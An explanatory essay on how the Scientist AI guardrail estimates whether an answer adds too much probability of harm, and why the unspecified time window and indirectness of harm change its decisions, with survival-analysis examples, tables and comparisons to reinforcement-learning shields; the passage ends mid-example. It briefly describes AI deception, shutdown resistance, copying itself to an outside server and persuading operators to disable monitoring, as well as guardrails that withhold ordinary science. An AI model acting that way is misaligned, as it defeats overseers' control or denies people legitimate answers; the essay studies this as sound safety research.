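# How far ahead and how indirectly a harm should count when an AI decides whether to withhold an answer

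## How an AI that refuses by estimated harm works, and what it leaves open about time

Scientist AI is a design for an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors have developed it in papers published since 2024. Much of the work now happens at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from Be Giant.

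The design includes a check on outgoing answers, which Bengio and the co-authors call a guardrail. Before giving an answer, the system estimates the probability that releasing it would lead to some specified harm. If the estimate is too high, the system withholds the answer.

Someone has to specify which harms count, including how long after the answer they may occur and how indirectly the answer may contribute to them. A correct answer about nitrogen fertiliser can raise a harvest this year, help someone build a bomb next year and contribute to an algal bloom in a lake twenty years later. Given enough time and intermediaries, almost any useful knowledge contributes to some injury, so a guardrail with no limit on either might withhold much ordinary science. A guardrail that counted only harm in the following week would leave out the algal bloom and probably the bomb.

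### A predictor without goals

Developers of today's chatbots first train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that both stages can produce goal-seeking that nobody asked for, which may appear as harmless flattery or as deception and resistance to shutdown. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ability to act on the world. Their alternative design is meant to avoid the problem by keeping the intelligence, removing the goals, and limiting the affordances to outputting probabilities.

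The Predictor produces this output. It takes a statement and some context, and returns the chance that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. The system calculates this number using Bayesian inference or an approximation to it. It starts by spreading belief across a broad range of possible theories of the world, favouring simpler ones, then shifts belief towards theories that explain the data well and averages their predictions. If two theories fit the data equally well, and the chance of some harm is 40% under one and zero under the other, the estimate is 20%.

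Two training rules are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Under the first, most text enters the training data as a record of what a particular person said at a particular time. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as facts. The Predictor therefore learns to explain what people say rather than to imitate it, as a chatbot does. The second rule forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers in the world, so training never rewards the Predictor for making its own forecasts come true. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's team who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The forecast is accurate only because the player could influence the result.

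The Predictor can still forecast consequences when asked, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on that ability.

### The guardrail, step by step

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact form of the check, and a toy example from LawZero shows how it works. A user submits the statement that following steps X, Y and Z will yield five grams or more of a lethal toxin. The Predictor computes an answer of 55%. Before the user sees it, the scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable program code around the Predictor, queries the Predictor for two more probabilities: how likely the specified harm is if the user receives the 55% figure, and how likely it is if the user receives nothing. LawZero supposes that the first is 30%. If the second is 1%, the scaffold finds the difference too large and returns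 a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the number.

The outcome in those two questions is the harm event, H, which either happens or does not. If the designers define H as "at least one person dies of the toxin", H happens whether one person dies or a thousand do, but not if fifty people are hospitalized and all recover.

The system measures the harm an answer would add by comparing it with abstention, which means giving no answer. In the toxin case, answering raises the probability of H from 1% to 30%. If the probability were 30% either way, perhaps because the recipe is in every library, the answer would add no harm and the system would release it despite the high absolute risk.

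The 2026 paper measures the addition in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.60. A probability of 30% gives odds of 3 to 7 and log-odds of about −0.85, so the toxin answer adds 3.75. This scale is sensitive to changes in small risks. A rise of 0.1 percentage points adds 0.69 when the probability starts at 0.1%, but only 0.004 when it starts at 50%.

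The system withholds an answer if it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold, α. If α is 0.7, the system withholds any answer that would roughly double the odds of H or raise them further. The toxin answer multiplies the odds by about 42, so the system would withhold it.

In full, the rule has two lines:

Δ = max { 0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)) }

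If Δ ≥ α, give no prediction. If Δ < α, release q.

Here Q is the Predictor, q is its answer to the query, and "logit" means log-odds. The context c normally includes the user's query and may include the history of earlier queries. The "do" marks an intervention, so the Predictor predicts what would follow if the scaffold set this one output to q and kept treating every other query as before. Sometimes releasing a forecast changes the outcome, as when a predicted share price moves the market. The scaffold then searches for a value of q that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it.

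The maximum with zero means that an answer which lowers the risk scores zero and earns no credit. It also means that a threshold of exactly zero would block every answer, since Δ can never fall below it. Designers who want any output at all must therefore accept some added risk. (The paper also clips probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, so that the logarithms stay finite, and sets a separate limit on the total risk from many answers.)

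Bengio and colleagues state the assumption behind the comparison with abstention, which is that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and normally leads to inaction. That assumption does not hold when a nurse asks for an antidote and gets no answer. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis for cases where abstention is itself risky.

The two lines set no time limit on harm. They take H as given, and H can be any statement the Predictor is able to evaluate. The Montreal example includes a date, so designers could also write "within ten years of the answer" into H without changing the rule. That period, the time window T, is how long after an answer a harm still counts towards H. Designers could also leave the window out.

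How much the window matters depends partly on the hazard rate, the chance per year that the harm happens given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is 10% a year, then out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the harm happens in 100 during the first year and in 90 during the second, which is 10% of the 900 that remain. The probability of H is therefore 10% with a one-year window and 19% with a two-year window, even though the world is the same in both cases.

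### How three papers handle time

The idea of checking each action as it comes up goes back to the 2024 work. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that tests before release are spot checks, and a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something, or that the system recognised the test and behaved well during it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore looked for an upper limit on the probability of harm that a guardrail could compute for every action while the system runs. They used the most pessimistic theories that remain plausible given the data, whose harm probability can serve as a cautious estimate.

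That paper leaves the definition of harm almost entirely open, but it offers one worked interpretation. An agent in some state s considers an action a. A theory of the world gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a specification gives the probability that s′ counts as harmful. Multiplying the two and adding up over all next states gives the probability of harm:

P(H | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H | s′)

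If opening a valve leads to a leak one time in ten, and the specification counts half of all leaks as harmful, the probability of harm is 5%. This estimate covers only the next step, which could last a second or a year depending on how steps are defined. A harm that takes longer can count only if the specification already treats some earlier state as harmful, such as a crack in a dam long before any flood.

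A one-step view makes some sense for an agent that takes many small actions, because the guardrail can check again before the next one. It fits a released answer much less well, because the guardrail can't take back what a reader has learned. It therefore has to count the answer's later effects when deciding whether to release it.

Bengio and colleagues look further ahead in the 2025 paper. They propose that a Scientist AI should predict whether another system's action could plausibly cause harm "either in the short-term or the long-term". For narrow systems such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, they also propose that the guardrail assess "potential long-term harm". They don't specify a number of years for either phrase. Their guardrail compares the probability of harm itself with the threshold, while the later one compares the amount that an answer adds to that probability. The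 2025 guardrail would therefore withhold the toxin recipe even though it is in every library.

The system collects the plausible interpretations of a safety instruction, estimates the probability that an output violates at least one of them, and rejects the output if that probability is too high. This is meant to cope with vague human language, but it also gives an instruction without a date the longest window that anyone could plausibly read into it. Suppose the instruction is "cause no serious harm", and one plausible reading covers the next year while another covers the next fifty. Any harm within one year is also a harm within fifty, so the shorter reading makes no difference, and the probability of violating at least one reading is the probability of serious harm within fifty years.

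Averaging over the readings would give a milder result. If the chance of harm is 2% within one year and 20% within fifty years, and the two readings get equal weight, the estimate is 11%. The 2026 paper relies on the Predictor's ability to represent several interpretations of H at once, and presents this as a way to keep decisions conservative. In either case, the decision depends on a time window that nobody has chosen.

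By 2026, Bengio and colleagues treat the whole matter as one for people to decide. They write that the designers choose H, that this choice is normative (it depends on values as well as facts), and that they do not resolve it. They add that a definition robust enough to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) by itself. They accept an imperfect H because it never enters the Predictor's training and affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is reassuring about hidden goals, but less so for a chemist waiting for an answer, because the guardrail decides whether to give one.

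Their examples of H describe specific harms but set no date by which the harm must have occurred. In one, the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. In another, a single actor holds economic, computational or political resources "beyond a specified threshold". In the last, a chatbot causes severe mental-health harm to N users who were healthy at the start, and the damage is expected to build up over a long period of gradual influence. The designers would have to fill in the number of users and the amount of resources, but the examples have no similar blank for a date.

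The horizon mentioned in the 2026 paper is the bounded period during which the system is deployed and answers questions, not how far ahead a harm counts. A system deployed for six months can give an answer in its first week that injures someone nine years later, and the end of the deployment doesn't determine whether that injury counts.

### What the safety argument leaves out

The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses one danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way and so lets a damaging plan past the guardrail. The chance of this is at most the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of accuracy before training begins, and the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both should be small but does not establish this for specific cases.

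Bengio and colleagues exclude from the theorem honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, and deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information for even an ideal reasoner to recognise a given hazard. This gap could matter a lot for harms nobody has yet had time to observe.

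That last exclusion limits what the authors prove, not what the guardrail does. The same paper gives the risk of misuse as a reason not to release the Predictor's answers unchecked. The 2025 paper lists misuses including bioweapons, explosives and tailored election propaganda, and proposes the guardrail as one of the defences. Even with the same α and an equally honest Predictor, whether the guardrail catches any of these misuses depends on how H is defined. If H is "someone dies of poison that a user made", the forecast has to account for what the user is likely to do with the answer, and the guardrail withholds the answer to the toxin query. If H is "the operators can no longer shut the system down", the same answer barely changes the probability of harm, and the user receives the figure of 55%.

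Writing misuse into H has another drawback, because the theorem is strongest for harms that need many coordinated errors, and some misuse may need only one. The mental-health example imagines 100 users, each with 100 safety-critical turns of conversation, all of which the guardrail must wrongly approve for the harm to occur. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. These figures are only illustrative. But a poisoning may need just one wrong approval, and the same arithmetic then gives a share of one in a hundred. The guardrail can still screen for such misuse, but with far less mathematical support.

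The missing date is also a problem in cases of misuse. A poisoner may act within the week or keep the toxin in a freezer for three years, and if H is defined only as "someone dies", it is unclear whether the Predictor should count the second case.

### Late harm and indirect harm

So far "long-term" has meant two things, delay and causal distance, and a harm can have one without the other. The time window limits delay, and a delayed harm is one that an answer causes after the window has closed. Causal distance is how indirect the path from answer to harm is. Designers might measure it by the number of causal steps, by how much of the answer's influence remains along the path, or by the number of intervening acts, meaning other people's free choices between the answer and the harm.

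Suppose a user asks how likely a named bank is to run out of cash this month, and the system answers 40%. The user posts the figure, a journalist repeats it, and thousands of depositors withdraw their money. On the third day the bank fails, and a local firm with its account there cannot pay its staff. The harm took three days and depended on many people's separate decisions.

Suppose a homeowner asks whether a certain mineral fibre would insulate a loft, and the system correctly answers that it very probably would. The homeowner installs it, breathes in the dust, and develops lung disease thirty years later. Once the homeowner has acted on the answer, the disease develops slowly and does not depend on anyone else's choices.

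If the AI counted only harms that occur within a year, it would include the unpaid wages but not the lung disease. If it counted only harms that occur before someone other than the user makes a free choice, it would include the lung disease but not the wages.

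## What happens to the estimate as the time window grows

A harm event H with a ten-year window covers every future that H covers with a one-year window, so it is at least as probable. This matters most for a guardrail that compares the probability of H itself with a fixed threshold, as the 2025 design does. If the designers lengthen the window but keep the same threshold, the guardrail withholds everything it withheld before, and possibly more.

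True probabilities always obey this rule, but a trained Predictor only approximates them. Bengio and colleagues describe a neural network's quick, single-pass answers as "potentially incoherent". Testers can check for incoherence by asking about the same event with different dates. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes one such test, in which a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year must not fall as the year gets later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) relates such tests to scope insensitivity, a human bias in which probability estimates change too little with the size of what is being judged. A Predictor with that bias might put the chance of a poisoning at 2% for both one year and fifty, wrongly suggesting that the length of the window doesn't matter.

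### A constant hazard and a fading one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an answer creates a hazard rate of 0.002 a year and that nothing else can cause the harm. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) sets out the standard way to turn such a rate into a probability. Cut the future into short intervals of length Δt. The chance of getting through one interval without harm is about 1 − 0.002 × Δt, and the chance of getting through T years is the product of all these factors. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−0.002T), so the probability of harm within the window is

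P(T) = 1 − exp(−0.002T)

The estimate passes a 1% threshold after 5.03 years, so a guardrail with a six-year window would withhold the answer, while one with a four-year window would release it.

Now suppose that the hazard starts at 0.002 but fades by a factor of exp(−0.2t), where t is the number of years since the answer, so it halves about every three and a half years. The hazard from describing a software flaw might fade this way as owners install the fix. Over an unlimited future the hazard adds up to 0.002 / 0.2 = 0.01. The probability of harm therefore never exceeds 1 − exp(−0.01), or 0.995%, and the guardrail releases the answer however long the window is.

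| Time window | Harm probability, constant hazard | Harm probability, fading hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| 10 years | 1.98% | 0.86% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 0.995% |
| 500 years | 63.2% | 0.995% |

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) gives a convenient measure for comparing such cases, "years at risk", which is the number of years at the initial level of risk that would equal all the risk in an endless future. The fading hazard amounts to five years at its starting level, just short of the 5.03 years that the constant hazard needs to reach 1%. The probability would pass 1% in the sixteenth year if the hazard started at 0.0021, or after about 21 years if it started at 0.002 but a residue of 0.00001 a year never faded. In the second case, the probability would then keep rising towards certainty.

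In general, the probability depends on the accumulated hazard, Λ, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole window:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−Λ(T))

*Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) explains that the probability tends to 1 if and only if Λ grows without limit. If Λ levels off, the event never happens in some share of cases, which statisticians sometimes call the cure fraction (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021). This share is about 99% for the fading hazard.

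A hazard can fade and still accumulate without limit. If the hazard after t years is 0.002 / (1 + t), the accumulated hazard over T years is 0.002 × ln(1 + T), which has no upper bound, so the harm is eventually certain. But its probability takes 151 years to reach 1% and roughly 10 to the power of 150 years to reach 50%. Eubanks shows that if the hazard falls slightly faster, in proportion to 1/t raised to any power above 1, there is a positive chance that the harm never happens. Whether harm is certain over an unlimited window can therefore depend on a difference that nobody could detect over a century.

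A Predictor would usually be uncertain whether a hazard is constant or fading. Suppose it assigns 10% probability to the constant hazard and 90% to the fading one. Its average estimate passes 1% between the tenth and eleventh years and approaches 11% as the window grows. The cautious estimate follows the more pessimistic theory, so it passes 1% after 5.03 years and approaches 100%. With an unlimited window, a guardrail that uses the cautious estimate therefore withholds the answer if even one plausible theory contains a hazard that never fades away.

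### Staying safe forever

Control engineers find the same division when they calculate a system's safety probability, the chance that it stays within safe limits despite random disturbances. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, describe two cases for an infinite time window. If the safe limits contain a region that the system can never leave once inside, the safety probability is the chance of reaching that region without first leaving the safe limits. If there is no such region, the safety probability is zero.

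Suppose a boat's motor halves its distance from a buoy every minute, and then a gust pushes the boat up to one metre either way. The boat is safe within three metres of the buoy. Once it is within two metres it stays there, because the motor brings it within one metre and the gust adds at most one more. Now suppose the gusts instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, so there is no limit to their size. In any minute the boat has at least a 0.27% chance of leaving the safe zone. Its chance of staying safe for 1,000 minutes is at most 7%, and this chance approaches zero as the time window grows.

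*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) explains the first case by saying that the safe limits must contain an "attractor". *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states the result as a theorem about "absorbing sets", regions that the system cannot leave. Wu, Ong and Xue prove the newest form in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026). Some starting point has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe limits contain a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Finding that region requires knowing which disturbances can occur, but not how likely each one is.

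For an answer, the equivalent of such a region is a state of the world in which the answer can no longer cause the harm. In the software flaw example, if attackers exploit the flaw at a rate of 0.002 a year until someone removes it for good, at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance that they ever succeed is 0.002 / 0.202, or 0.99%, even with an unlimited window. If H is injury to one named person, it becomes impossible once that person has died of something else, whereas if H is "someone dies of this toxin", it stays possible for as long as there are people and the recipe survives. A narrow description of the victim can therefore limit the estimate even if the designers set no date.

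The comparison is imperfect because these theorems describe systems with fixed rules and disturbances that are independent from one step to the next, whereas societies change their laws, defences and technology. Eubanks allows the risk to differ from year to year and finds that indefinite survival requires the yearly risk to shrink towards zero. A single danger that stays constant rules out indefinite survival, however quickly the others fade.

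### A fixed threshold over a longer plan

A common safety rule in robot planning, the chance constraint, requires that a robot's probability of staying safe through every step of a plan be at least a threshold δ. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that this probability is a product with one factor per step, so it falls as the planner looks further ahead. If every step is 99% safe and δ is 90%, a ten-step plan passes at 90.4% and an eleven-step plan fails at 89.5%. They conclude that the rule does not scale to longer plans unless the planner adjusts δ.

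Designers of a guardrail could make the same adjustment. If the hazard is constant, a limit of 1% over five years corresponds to about 18% over a hundred years, and raising the threshold to match would keep the decision the same for any window. But the hundred-year guardrail would also release an answer with a 15% chance of killing someone next week and no risk afterwards.

Zhitnikov and Indelman prefer to check each future step separately, so that the requirement does not tighten as the plan gets longer. But a guardrail that works this way can allow many small risks that add up. A hundred steps, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, have a 63% chance of causing at least one harm.

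The limits that engineers can prove also become looser as the window grows. One standard method, which Laurenti and Lahijanian analyse, guarantees a safety probability of at least 1 − (η + βN), where η is a limit on the risk from the starting position, β is the most that the risk can grow in any single step, and N is the number of steps. The method counts every step as if it were as risky as the worst one. For the fading hazard, with β at 0.002 a year and η at zero, it can rule out a harm probability above 1% for only five years, although the true probability never gets that high. A guardrail that relied on such guarantees would treat the fading hazard as constant.

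### Comparing an answer with silence

So far we have assumed that only the answer can cause harm. Usually there is also a background hazard, which remains even if the system says nothing. A background hazard of 0.0001 a year raises the probability of H above 1% after 100.5 years. With a longer window, a guardrail that applies a 1% limit to the absolute probability of H would withhold even harmless answers, such as the answer to seven times eight.

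The 2026 guardrail avoids this by counting only the harm that answering adds compared with abstaining. But the effect of the window then depends on how designers measure that added harm and how common the harm already is.

Since the probability of harm is 1 − exp(−Λ), its odds are (1 − exp(−Λ)) / exp(−Λ), or exp(Λ) − 1. The log-odds are therefore

logit(1 − exp(−Λ)) = ln(exp(Λ) − 1)

When the accumulated hazard Λ is small, exp(Λ) − 1 is close to Λ, so the added log-odds are close to the logarithm of the ratio of the accumulated hazard with the answer to that without it. If both hazards are constant, the number of years cancels out of that ratio. When Λ is large, the −1 makes almost no difference and the log-odds are close to Λ, so the added log-odds are close to the accumulated hazard that the answer adds, which keeps growing with the window.

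One example is a common harm with a background hazard of 1 a year, to which the answer adds 0.002 a year. A rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance of at least one such harm in the first year, since some years would contain several and others none. A second example is a rare harm with a background hazard of 0.0001 a year, to which the answer adds 0.00001 a year.

| Time window | Common harm: added probability (percentage points) | Common harm: added log-odds | Rare harm: added probability (percentage points) | Rare harm: added log-odds |
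|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.074 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0953 |
| 10 years | 0.00009 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0954 |
| 100 years | practically 0 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.0958 |

For the common harm, the added probability shrinks toward zero as the window grows, because the harm is almost certain to happen anyway. The added log-odds grow by about 0.002 a year, so with α at 0.7, the guardrail would withhold the answer once the window reached 350 years. By then, the chance that the harm has still not happened is about 10⁻¹⁵² without the answer and half that with it, a difference too small for any forecaster to have evidence for.

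For the rare harm, the added log-odds barely change over a century, while the added probability grows almost a hundredfold. Epidemiologists know both patterns from studies that follow patients for different lengths of time. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, note that risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios can all depend on how long a study lasts. The ratio of two hazard rates does not, as long as the rates stay proportional. When the hazard is low, the risk ratio is close to the hazard ratio. For example, *Population attributable fraction* reports a hazard ratio of 1.39 from a health study in Alameda County, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.388.

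Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, argues against using odds ratios to judge how much a risk matters. Over a very short follow-up, the odds ratio can be huge even though hardly anyone has become ill. The same objection applies to a threshold set in log-odds, since doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds whether the risk starts at one in a million or one in three.

### When a longer window releases an answer

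A guardrail that measures added harm can become less strict as the window grows. Suppose an answer adds the fading hazard from before, starting at 0.002, to a constant background of 0.0001 a year. In the first year, the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 19, which adds 2.95 to the log-odds, far above an α of 0.7. Over a century, the background accumulates as much hazard as the answer ever adds, and the added log-odds fall to just under 0.7. Over a thousand years, they fall to 0.1. The guardrail would therefore withhold this answer with a ten-year window but release it with a thousand-year one, because the background hazard keeps accumulating while the answer's added hazard is concentrated in the first few years.

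Kraemer describes a hypothetical risk factor for which even the direction of the effect depends on how long the study runs. Eventually 30% of people with the factor fall ill, usually early, compared with 50% of people without it, who fall ill later. The factor therefore looks harmful in any study that ends before about year 18 and protective in any longer one. Instructions for an operation that kills some patients at once but saves more over twenty years could show the same reversal. A guardrail with a short window might withhold the instructions, while one with a long window would count no added harm.

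### What clipping does

To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to between ε and 1 − ε, where ε can be any number above zero and below one half. If ε is one in a million, the system treats every probability above 99.9999% as exactly 99.9999%.

For the common harm, the background probability alone reaches that ceiling after 13.8 years (the natural logarithm of a million). From then on, the two probabilities are equal and the added log-odds are zero. Even before then, the added log-odds never exceed 0.03. With clipping, the guardrail therefore releases the answer at every window, whereas without clipping it would withhold the answer for windows longer than 350 years.

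If the answer adds a larger amount, 0.1 a year to the background of 1, the guardrail would withhold it for windows between seven and about thirteen years, but release it for shorter and longer ones. The added log-odds reach the threshold of 0.7 at seven years. After about twelve and a half years, the probability with the answer hits the ceiling while the probability without it continues to rise, so the added log-odds shrink, falling below 0.7 shortly after thirteen years.

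Clipping can also hide a large increase in a tiny risk. Suppose an answer raises the risk of some catastrophe a hundredfold, from one in a billion a year to one in ten million. With a one-year window, both probabilities are below one in a million, so the system rounds both up to that value. The added log-odds stay at zero until the window reaches ten years, then rise, passing 0.7 at about twenty.

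Designers can't sensibly choose the time window without estimating the probability of background harm, because that probability determines whether a longer window makes the guardrail stricter, makes it laxer or hardly affects it. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework needs no separate assumption about this probability, which is true in the sense that the rule gives a result for any value.

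### Leaving the window out

If the designers leave the date out of H and mean by this that harm counts however late it comes, they are choosing an unlimited window. With constant hazards, the result then depends mainly on the measure:

| What the guardrail compares with its threshold | Result with an unlimited window |
|---|---|
| Absolute probability, with a lasting background hazard | Withholds every answer, including harmless ones |
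| Added probability, with a lasting background hazard | Releases every answer |
| Added log-odds without clipping | Withholds every answer that adds a lasting hazard, however small |
| Added log-odds with clipping, with a lasting background hazard | Releases every answer |

The third row follows from the log-odds formula, because the answer always raises the log-odds by at least the accumulated hazard it adds. A lasting added hazard therefore eventually exceeds any threshold. If the answer's hazard fades, the unclipped guardrail may release the answer, as in the example with the diluted danger. If there is no background hazard, the clipped guardrail still catches a lasting danger, because the probability of harm without the answer stays at the floor while the probability with it rises to the ceiling.

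The window matters least when the harm is rare, the guardrail uses the increase in log-odds, and the answer raises the hazard by a constant proportion. With a background hazard of 0.0001 a year and α set to 0.7, the guardrail withholds answers that roughly double the hazard and releases those that raise it by a tenth, whether the window is one year or a hundred.

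## The case for a fixed time window

The simplest way to decide which late harms count is to write a deadline into H, such as "within five years of the answer". Harm counts in full before the deadline and not at all after it. The case for this rule is practical, so designers can adopt it without believing that later harm matters less.

A fixed time window limits how much the system has to calculate. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of possible futures often grows exponentially with how far ahead a controller looks. If each step can go two ways, ten steps give 1,024 possible futures and thirty give more than a billion.

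A deadline also tells people when to check the forecasts. Suppose a system releases 10,000 answers, each with an estimated 0.1% chance of causing harm within a year. About ten harms should follow, and sixty would suggest that the Predictor underestimates the risk. With a fifty-year window, the same check takes fifty years. (It is only a partial check for the 2026 guardrail, which compares answering with abstaining. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had withheld an answer that it released.)

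Some safety proposals require more than a forecast. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) sets out a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA in which a "gatekeeper" AI must prove an upper limit on the probability that a second AI's actions have significantly unsafe consequences. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the second AI's surroundings, and teams of people must audit that model. Auditing a model of an electricity grid over the next day is already hard, and auditing a model of society over the next century would be far harder.

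### How a shield looks ahead

The most developed form of the fixed window comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A shield is a program that blocks the agent's actions when it calculates that they are too dangerous. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield with a horizon of h steps and a tolerance θ. In state s, it allows action a if

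P_max(safe for h steps | s, a) ≥ 1 − θ

The "max" means that the agent is assumed to behave as safely as possible after the action, so the shield allows an action if at least one way of continuing would keep the agent safe for h steps with high enough probability.

Suppose a delivery drone acts in one-minute steps and θ is 5%. The drone can land where it is, which is safe. It can cross a ridge, where gusts give it a 3% chance of crashing in the first minute, and then land safely. Or it can fly out over a lake, which is safe for two minutes, but in the third the battery runs low and the drone has a 20% chance of crashing whatever it does. With a horizon of two steps, the shield allows all three actions. With a horizon of three, it blocks the lake, because the drone's best chance of staying safe there is 80%.

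It makes sense to assume that a drone will act as safely as possible after its current action, because the shield will check its next action too. The same assumption makes much less sense for an answer, because even a toxin recipe is harmless if the reader behaves as safely as possible. A guardrail therefore has to predict what readers are likely to do.

When no action meets the limit, the shield allows only actions whose chance of staying safe is within a small margin of the best available. The guardrail's equivalent fallback is to abstain.

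Brorholt and colleagues' shield uses the agent's experience to estimate a range for each probability, so it doesn't need the exact values. If the chance of disaster lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a "robust" shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, as a cautious guardrail would. An "optimistic" shield uses the 10% and lets the agent go ahead, which also produces more data.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a robust shield using only a fixed set of past data. They estimate a range for each probability, chosen so that all the true probabilities lie inside their ranges with high confidence. In most of their tests, the shield kept the system from settling on an unsafe way of acting. But narrow ranges require a lot of data. With their formula, estimating the chance of a given result to within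 about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 200 observations of an action, and estimating it to within one point takes about 20,000. That many observations may be available for events that take a minute, but rarely for events that take decades.

### When permitted steps add up

After the drone crosses the ridge, the shield no longer counts the risk of that crossing. It therefore allows the drone to cross a second ridge with the same 3% risk, which brings the total risk to 5.9%, above the 5% tolerance. After twenty such ridges, the total is 46%. Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues both say that their shields ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

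Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study the general form of this problem in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In one of their examples, an agent passes through three stages. The last has an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. One risky action brings the total risk to 19%, and two bring it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, whether the shield should allow a risky action at the second stage therefore depends on whether the agent took one at the first. A common type of shield does not take this history into account and compares each action only with the safest one available at that moment. The 2026 Scientist AI guardrail similarly compares each answer with abstention.

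Keeping a record of past risk helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do everything designers might want. For example, a coin toss might send an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, with a 50% limit on the total chance of death. An agent that would choose the deadly door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. The shield detects only the room the agent enters, so it can't distinguish between these agents. To guarantee the limit, it must block the deadly door in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would choose the deadly door only in that room and so was within the limit. The process takes only two steps, so a short time window doesn't avoid the problem.

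Designers therefore have to choose between enforcing a firm limit and never interfering with an acceptable agent. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield (in a different sense from Brorholt's) that adds up the avoidable risk an agent has taken and permits only the safest actions once the allowance runs out. It blocks few actions but doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. Their "pessimistic" shield guarantees this by assuming the worst about what the agent would have done elsewhere, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that a shield allowing no avoidable risk would permit.

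*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) guarantees that the agent stays within the limit by making it carry a risk allowance from step to step. Before each action, the agent must divide its allowance among the possible results. If the drone starts with 5%, the first ridge uses up 3 percentage points. If it survives, its allowance is (5 − 3) / 0.97, or about 2.06%, which is too little for another ridge.

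Their proof has no deadline, so a risk budget doesn't strictly need one. The proof does require that the designers know the probabilities that matter for safety and that the smallest achievable risk is within the limit at the start. Over an endless future, an unavoidable hazard that never fades breaks the second condition, because the harm eventually becomes certain.

### The exploding bandit

In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues used a small experiment to show the effect of accumulating risk. The experiment was a "bandit", a standard test problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an arm and receives a partly random reward. Theirs had ten arms, each with ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, then updated its beliefs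 after each reward.

The bandit exploded and the episode ended if a single reward exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold near the average reward expected from the best arm, so an agent pursuing high rewards tended to run into danger. They compare this to a conflict between profit and safety.

Each episode lasted up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail rejected every arm whose estimated chance of exploding on that step was above a threshold. If it rejected all ten arms, the episode ended without an explosion. Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

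One guardrail knew the true chance of an explosion for every arm. With a low enough threshold, it prevented almost all explosions, but with a threshold of 0.1 it allowed many. Forecasting errors can't explain this, since the guardrail made none. A 10% risk at each step gives a total risk over 25 steps of

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

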